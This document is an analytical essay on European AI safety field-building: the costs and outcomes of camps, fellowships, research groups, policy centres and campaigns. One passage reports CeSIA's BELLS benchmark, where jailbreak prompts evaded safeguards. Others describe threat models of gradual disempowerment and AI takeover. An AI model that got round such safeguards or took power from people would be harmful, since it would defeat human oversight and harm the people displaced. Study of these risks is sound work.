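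Arb looked up 101 people from the camp's fourth to sixth editions and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work on their camp project. Eight of them, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. Arb then estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. Only 24 of about 249 past participants answered its survey, and four of them called the camp pivotal. If only those four became researchers because of the camp, the rate would be 1.6%.

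Arb estimated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, assuming 100 participants a year and an annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The organisers later quoted donors a range of $12,000 to $30,000. This range pairs the small budget with the 5% rate and the large budget with the 10% rate, which implies that paying participants doubles their chances of becoming researchers. If the rate were 7.9% at both budgets, the cost would be about $7,600 with the small budget and $38,000 with the large one. At 1.6%, it would be at least $37,500.

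Even so, this is better evidence than ML4Good has published. Arb checked what people had done, and publishing research is a harder test than being "highly involved". Because the tests differ, Arb's $12,000 and ML4Good's €2,000 don't show that the bootcamp is six times as good.

Alumni of the camp founded several of the organisations in this field, including ACS in Prague and the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Camp projects later raised about $1.4 million in grants, of which $594,000 went to one project on policy for high-risk AI. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began at the camp, guessed that without the camp they would have entered the field full-time at least a year later. The camp may be more likely to help people enter the field sooner than to change their careers completely.

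The camp was still hard to fund. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX money, and after the exchange collapsed the organisers froze $255,000 in case creditors reclaimed it. According to AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case*, they then froze a year's salaries for three staff, the operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organisers ran another edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000, but the funder had earmarked it for participants' stipends.

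AI Safety Camp's organisers appealed for money again a year later. The 2025 version of the camp's *Funding Case* budgeted $40,000 for an edition with 25 projects, $70,000 for 35, and $300,000 for 40 projects with stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 per person. Remmelt (2025) made the same case to donors in *We don't want to post again*, and one reader, John Salter, asked whether stipends might account for most of the cost and little of the benefit. Linda Linsefors, another organiser, calculated that stipends would take 76% of the full budget. The organisers offered them only to participants who said the money would help, and believed they helped people commit and spared them side jobs. That may be right, but the camp had run for years with many unpaid participants, and a donor could reasonably have paid for the organisers first.

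The camp's breadth was another difficulty. It supported technical research alongside campaigns to stop AI development, and its organisers considered jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance. One commenter suggested letting donors choose which kind of project to fund. The organisers were reluctant because they spent more than half their time on general support and feared that earmarked money would cause conflict. Another commenter, responding to *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, blamed the choice of leaders more than the programme.

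### Four days in Prague

The Human-aligned AI Summer School, which Epistea supports, is for people who already understand machine learning. Its fourth edition, held from 17 to 20 July 2024, invited PhD students, researchers outside academia and talented students to lectures, workshops and panels that focused more on ways of thinking about alignment than on the latest results (Human-aligned AI Summer School, 2024). Participants had time to discuss project ideas but had no final project.

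The third edition, in 2022, was planned for 150 people, according to Longterm Wiki's *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School*. Its $110,000 grant comes to about $730 per person if all 150 attended and the school had no other funding. The school assessed applications as they arrived, and *Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025)* was still looking for participants in late June, a month before the start. A year later, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026)* announced a sixth edition. The school has lasted, but there seem to be no published figures on what its participants did next. It would be hard to attribute much of a PhD student's later work to a four-day school, since the student was already interested enough to apply.

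### CHERI leaves Geneva

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) chose 21 fellows from about 80 applicants for its 2022 summer fellowship, which ran for eight weeks, mostly online, and paid each fellow CHF 6,000. CHERI had advertised in Swiss university newsletters and deliberately accepted a few applicants who knew little about the field. It considered them riskier choices but thought they were less likely to find a similar place elsewhere.

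CHERI moved the whole fellowship to Geneva for 2023 (CHERI, 2023). Applicants did short tasks that took about 60 to 90 minutes, and those who passed had a 20-minute interview. The fellowship covered global catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics, but CHERI particularly wanted people interested in governance because it had close connections with policy organisations.

In 2024 the Swiss organisation CHERI became Pivotal Research, a name chosen to reflect its work beyond Switzerland, and held its next fellowship in London, at the shared office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). The nine-week programme offered a £5,000 stipend, help with travel and accommodation, and weekday meals (Pivotal Research, 2024). When a reader asked about the move, the organisers said that only the fellowship had relocated, mainly because the Swiss network was comparatively small. They had also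 concluded that fellowships were a poor way to build a new hub, because they were seasonal and did little to keep people in a place.

Pivotal expected most mentoring to happen online wherever the fellowship was held, so fellows gained mainly from working near other people in the field. At LISA in London, they would be near Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and participants in MATS, the mentoring programme earlier called SERI MATS. Meeting in person does seem to help fellows build contacts. When CHERI and two similar programmes surveyed their fellows in 2022, those who had been entirely remote could name about four people they would ask for a career favour, compared with about ten for those who had met in person at least part of the time. Fellows in Geneva had also worked together in one place, however, so London's particular advantage was access to people outside the cohort.

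In 2025 Pivotal began choosing mentors first and having fellows apply to them, which Pivotal Research's *Applications Open* (2025) said would give projects a clear scope from the start. That November, Pivotal Research's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reported that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions of up to six months. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many fellows went on to jobs, and there is no equivalent figure for Geneva.

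Switzerland lost a paid introductory programme that its students could join without leaving the country, and researchers and policy people lost a reason to meet each summer. Swiss students could still apply to London, but they had to compete with applicants from elsewhere. The reader who had asked about the move pointed out that London already had similar programmes and that mainland Europe was more neglected. This was a fair objection, especially since CHERI had been most distinctive for its willingness to take newcomers.

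Pivotal was probably right about hubs. After three summers of the fellowship, Switzerland still lacked a network large enough to keep it, though Zurich's local groups continued without it and the city later held its own conference. A fellowship in Geneva might have achieved more if there had been an organisation nearby with the money to hire its best fellows each September.

### Choosing a format

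The table compares the designs, using the organisers' own figures except for Arb's estimate.

| Programme | Time required | Approximate cost | Selection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 8 to 10 days, residential | €1,500 a place | Form and interview, mainly on motivation | 16 of the first 36 highly involved |
| Apart Research | A weekend, up to 6 months more for a few | $40 a head for the weekend | Open entry, then by quality of report | 30 placements from over 5,000 participants |
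| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, remote and part-time | $600 to $3,000 a head | By project | 5% to 10% became researchers (Arb) |
| Pivotal Research | 9 weeks, full-time | At least £10,500 a fellow for stipend, housing, travel and computing | By mentor | About 70% of recent fellows on extensions |
| Human-aligned AI Summer School | 4 days | $730 a head in 2022 | Rolling applications, technical knowledge assumed | None published |

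A hackathon is the obvious choice for people who have finished a reading course and cannot take time off. The host needs a room and a free weekend, and hardly anyone loses much if it goes badly. A hackathon would have suited the Dutch groups, which had plenty of course graduates and few mentors. A bootcamp makes more sense for people who are seriously considering a career change and can get away for eight days. It needs an experienced teacher, and the organiser should know of jobs or projects that participants could move on to.

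AI Safety Camp suits someone with a specific project and a few spare hours a week, if the research lead can keep a remote team together. EffiSciences' unsupervised study groups failed under similar conditions. Doctoral students who already know machine learning would probably get more from the Prague school than from a week of PyTorch exercises.

Of these programmes, a fellowship is the hardest to justify as a group's first project. About €30,000 pays for a bootcamp with 20 places, two or three of Apart's hackathons, or the direct costs of two or three fellows in London. Fellows can use that money well if they are ready for full-time research and have a good mentor, so an organiser should know who the mentors will be before advertising for fellows.

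## Setting up research groups, shared offices, policy centres and campaigns

Graduates of courses and bootcamps needed somewhere to work, and between 2022 and 2025 a few organisers on the continent tried to set up organisations that would employ them. Salaries and rent make this much more expensive than teaching, and the results are harder to count than bootcamp attendance.

### A research group inside a university

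Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed the core of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague in 2022. Kulveit had come from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. One half of ACS belonged to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute at Charles University whose members worked on subjects from statistical physics to cultural anthropology. The university side let ACS supervise master's and doctoral students and let young researchers work there without giving up an academic career. The other half was a nonprofit, which gave the founders more flexibility and let them pay competitive salaries.

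Other groups could copy this structure, but most would lack ACS's advantages. ACS had full funding before it advertised its first jobs, and Kulveit already had a research record that a university institute could judge.

Most alignment research is about how one developer can make one AI system do what the developer wants. But developers also answer to companies, companies to governments, and governments, to some extent, to citizens. ACS expected the problems in these relationships to affect one another. For example, an AI system that obeys its owner and is very good at persuasion would soon become a political problem. The founders also wanted better mathematics for describing organisations. Game theory describes how rivals or partners deal with each other, but it is much less useful for describing how a company and its employees shape each other.

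Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought this was a bad approach. He thought the relationship between developers and a single very capable AI was far harder and more lethal than any of the others, and that the skills needed for the others had almost nothing to do with it. In his view, people who could not make progress on the technical problem were turning to problems that looked easier and then drawing diagrams to connect the two.

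Kulveit replied that the real disagreement was about how abruptly AI would change. Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between systems too weak to help with alignment and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected more continuous progress, in which no single AI could overpower the rest of the world and politics would change greatly before the most dangerous systems arrived. He conceded that ACS's prospects would look much worse on Yudkowsky's assumptions. Another reader complained that "continuity" combined separate claims, such as that progress would be slow and that systems weak enough to be safe would be good enough to help. The criticism is fair, because slow progress alone would not make the technical problem easier.

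ACS's best-known later work, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), develops the same idea. It argues that humanity could lose control without any sudden takeover. Economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to do the work. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive and represented, but one funded by taxes on AI companies has much less. As firms replace employees, people also lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. The firms can then spend their growing wealth on politics, which makes the process harder to stop. Even in the best case, people would stay comfortable but lose their influence, and in the worst case AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

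Kulveit had made part of this argument in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, comparing such governments with states that depend on oil or diamonds and tend to be less democratic. Filan brought up Norway and Australia as counterexamples, and Kulveit answered that they probably had decent institutions before their resource wealth. That explains the exceptions but weakens the argument a little, because many democracies would also have decent institutions before AI replaced their workers.

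In 2025 ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published a version as a position paper, *Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. It has also drawn academic criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that it and a similar account by Kasirzadeh both assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The group is small; Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists only six contributors to this research, and in 2024 Kulveit told Filan that ACS was "slightly overstretched". It was dividing its time mainly between theory and experiments in which language models negotiated with each other. A new group could copy the experiments cheaply, because these need only ordinary paid access to a model.

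ACS Research was recruiting again in October 2025. *ACS is hiring* offered one- to two-year contracts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000 to $300,000. It also listed reasons not to apply, including frequent travel, irregular hours and a subject that could be psychologically hard. The group's entire 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including matching money, would pay two people for a year at the top of that range or eight at the bottom. ACS had started three years earlier as a place for people who wanted an academic setting in Europe, and was now also hiring in London and the Bay Area, where the field's researchers already lived.

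### Epistea and the house in Prague

ACS's grants passed through Epistea, which Kulveit and a few others had founded in 2019 to run rationality workshops. The pandemic stopped the workshops. In 2022 Irena Kotíková needed a fiscal sponsor for several projects, and she and Kulveit relaunched Epistea as a service organisation. It offered to handle money, staff and events for other people's projects, especially those in the EU.

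This lets a new group get an accountant without first founding a charity. But Epistea had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and overhead fees. If its clients lost their grants, Epistea would lose income when they most needed its help.

It also ran Fixed Point, a shared office on five floors in central Prague, with up to 50 desks, a common room for 60 people and a guesthouse with 10 beds. The house hosted the Prague Fall Season in autumn 2022, when 350 people visited. The organisers wanted to bring people together as large conferences do, but for a few months instead of a few days. Epistea (2023) reported supporting 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors with both money and space.

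The following year Epistea asked users to pay. *Announcing the Prague community space* set membership at €880 a month, or about €40 per working day, including lunch. Students and people with unstable incomes could ask for a discount.

Epistea said it had based the price on the monthly cost of running the house, but did not say how many members it had assumed. If it had assumed 50, a half-empty house would have lost up to €264,000 a year, enough for almost nine ML4Good camps. The loss would have been somewhat smaller because lunches would have cost less with fewer members. The 350 visitors came while the house was subsidised, so that figure is not much help in judging the risk. Epistea was still looking for long-term funding when it announced the new price.

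It expected 30 residents in autumn 2023 for a ten-week programme on rationality and clear thinking, which it distinguished from programmes on AI alignment. A donor interested only in AI safety would therefore have been paying partly for something else. Epistea was still handling ACS's money in 2025, but it is unclear whether the house, Fixed Point, closed after that season or only stopped advertising to strangers. For most groups, renting a few desks in a commercial coworking space, as in Berlin, would be a safer start than a house.

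### CeSIA in Paris

EffiSciences turned its AI work into a separate centre, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), in 2024. CeSIA has given both March and May as its founding month. It had no legal form of its own at first, and donors had to give through EffiSciences.

The budget in CeSIA's appeal on Manifund covered twelve months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries, equivalent to six full-time staff | $212,000 |
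| Research grants and internships | $50,000 |
| Talks, round tables and workshops | $24,000 |
| Offices, equipment, travel and other general expenses | $52,000 |
| Total | $338,000 |

Salaries come to about $35,000 per full-time post, less than half the lowest salary ACS later advertised. The centre planned to do advocacy, technical research and field-building at once. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why such a small, new organisation was attempting such different things, and whether it worried about being spread too thin.

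Florent Berthet, then running EffiSciences, agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work later, but CeSIA first wanted to find out which activities were worth keeping. More than 15 volunteers were helping, the teaching already ran smoothly, and the technical project needed few people. Berthet also argued that the activities supported each other, because the courses brought in volunteers and the research gave CeSIA a reason to meet public institutions.

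Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers. It had taken on a textbook, an online course and work with YouTubers, though it was handing ML4Good over to a separate organisation. It wrote that it might narrow its focus. Trying several projects is sensible for a new centre, but only if someone compares the results and drops the weaker ones. CeSIA had not yet published the project evaluations it had promised.

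The research project Berthet mentioned was BELLS, a benchmark for safeguards, which are the monitoring systems that companies put around a language model to catch dangerous requests and answers. Most tests examine the model itself, but CeSIA tested the safeguards. It found that each one detected less than 34.2% of the prompts in at least one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, added BELLS to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. BELLS was a good project for a small policy centre because it was cheap and gave staff a concrete failure to show to officials who might have had little patience for theory.

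The AI Safety Atlas textbook grew out of the accredited courses in Paris and was funded mainly by one Manifund regrantor, Ryan Kidd. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* counts about 150 university students a year and more than 550 people in training programmes, and says that courses chose the textbook on its merits. However, about 100 of the university students were at the French institutions where CeSIA taught the course, and 250 of the people in training programmes were at ML4Good, which the same people had created. The best evidence of outside demand is a course in Vancouver with 30 to 50 students per cohort, along with AI Safety Collab. The Atlas reports more than 300 Collab students in the second quarter of 2025, which is more than Collab's own organisers counted. Its figure of 7,300 independent readers a year is a projection.

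CeSIA's policy work is even harder to assess. It helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, but so did many others. The report on the expert consultation before the Paris summit cited CeSIA's submission 11 times. CeSIA also invited regulators and companies to a series of round tables, and on 11 February 2025 it held an official side event with Sorbonne University, *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks*, about the role of national AI safety institutes.

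France announced its own institute that month. CeSIA had been advising the government on the subject and had close links with the national laboratory that it expected to set up the institute. This shows that a centre less than a year old could get into the relevant meetings, but not that it changed France's decision.

European public money was available to some field-building projects. According to CeSIA's list of donors, Erasmus+ had paid for some of the ML4Good camps, although it turned down the biosecurity bootcamp.

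### KIRA in Berlin

The KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank founded by Daniel Privitera, had a much narrower scope. It concentrated on advising policymakers and explaining AI to the public, and left training students to others. Its finances are unusually easy to follow because German law requires lobbyists to declare them. Its first financial year began in March 2023, according to its entry in the official register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024), so it was probably founded around then.

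| | March to December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | €70,001–80,000 | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,001–30,000 | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Full-time equivalents in lobbying | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Largest donation | €30,001–40,000 | €50,001–60,000 | €110,001–120,000 |

The staff figures cover lobbying only, so the whole team may have been larger. They are also hard to reconcile with the spending, because at most €30,000 for two full-time people over ten months suggests very low pay or an unusual way of counting.

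None of the main AI safety funders appears among KIRA's large donors. Its biggest supporter in 2024 was Reinhard Wiesemann, a private donor, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). In 2025 the GTR Foundation supplied around two thirds of all donations, and the Mercator foundation gave between €10,001 and €20,000, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). KIRA depended on one donor at least as heavily as the groups backed by the main AI safety funders did.

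In its first campaign, KIRA pushed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and to place duties on the companies that make them as well as those that use them. When EU negotiators agreed a text along these lines in December 2023, KIRA urged the German government to approve it.

In March 2025, Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, asked the incoming German government to create an institute that would spot new AI trends early, advise on national security and do technical research. They wanted it to be a state-owned company so that it could hire quickly and pay well, and suggested a budget similar to that of Britain's institute, about €60 million a year. They said it would not regulate anyone. KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery and three ministries on the day it appeared.

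Germany decided in June 2026 to set up a national AI safety institute, which the digital minister said would follow the British model (DPA, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). KIRA had asked for much the same thing fifteen months earlier, but so had a group of German academics in an open letter. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the issue gained wider attention through a debate about whether criminals could use the AI model Claude Mythos against German banks and the rest of the financial system. KIRA's most likely contribution was having a detailed proposal ready when politicians suddenly wanted one.

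KIRA's staff also gained influence as individuals. AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera* lists him as a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice and a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which Philip Fox co-wrote. These are strong results for an organisation with about €175,000 a year in donations, roughly half of CeSIA's first budget. They probably depended a lot on who the staff were, which makes KIRA harder to copy than its budget suggests.

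Access to policymakers also pulls a think tank towards the government's agenda. KIRA's longest submission of 2025 was a 31-page study on how Germany could expand its computing capacity for AI. The study recommended better security for data centres, but also faster planning permission to build them, and many people in AI safety would rather see them built more slowly.

### Campaigning in public

Two Dutch organisations went to the public first. One was the Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in 2021 to get AI risk into newspapers and public debate. It placed opinion articles and organised debates. It also surveyed people before and after they read an article or watched a video about the risk, and some became more likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Few groups in this field have tried to measure the effect of publicity. However, survey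 answers do not show whether publicity changes votes or laws.

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in Utrecht in spring 2023. The group wants an international agreement to stop the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. Supporters first protested that May outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. A year later they demonstrated in 13 countries before the AI summit in Seoul, and they protested again around the Paris summit. The crowds were usually a few dozen people at most. PauseAI had a good deal in common with Barten's organisation, and in July 2023 he and Meindertsma argued for a pause together in Time magazine.

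The case for campaigning is that ministers care about what voters care about. CeSIA gives this reason for its own outreach and adds that officials also listen to their families and colleagues. Private briefings are also unlikely to bring about a pause, because AI companies would lose a great deal of money and oppose it. Publicity can also take very few staff. When CeSIA launched, it had about half a full-time post and a few volunteers working on public awareness, and one of the YouTube videos it advised on had more than three million views in a month. CeSIA took this to mean that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, which is an overestimate because some people watch twice and many French speakers live outside France.

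Academics and officials may avoid anyone they associate with protest. They may not distinguish PauseAI from a student group that uses the same vocabulary and shares some of its members. A professor willing to host a seminar on interpretability might refuse one that looks like recruitment for a demonstration. CeSIA listed polarisation among the main risks to its work because it saw a divide starting to form in France between researchers concerned with AI ethics and those concerned with AI safety. It tried to prevent this by inviting both groups to the same panels. KIRA was similarly cautious in insisting that its institute would not regulate.

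There is little evidence for either view. The Dutch university groups shared a forum with PauseAI, and lecturers in Amsterdam were still open to the subject. Protest does not necessarily put politicians off either. In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment it had made in Seoul. But politicians who sign open letters have different incentives from civil servants choosing whom to consult, and nobody would have counted the people who quietly stopped answering emails.

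An organiser who wants to run both a policy centre and a campaign should probably set up two organisations with different names and spokespeople. The campaign can then make demands that the policy centre would not, and the centre does not have to defend everything the campaign says.
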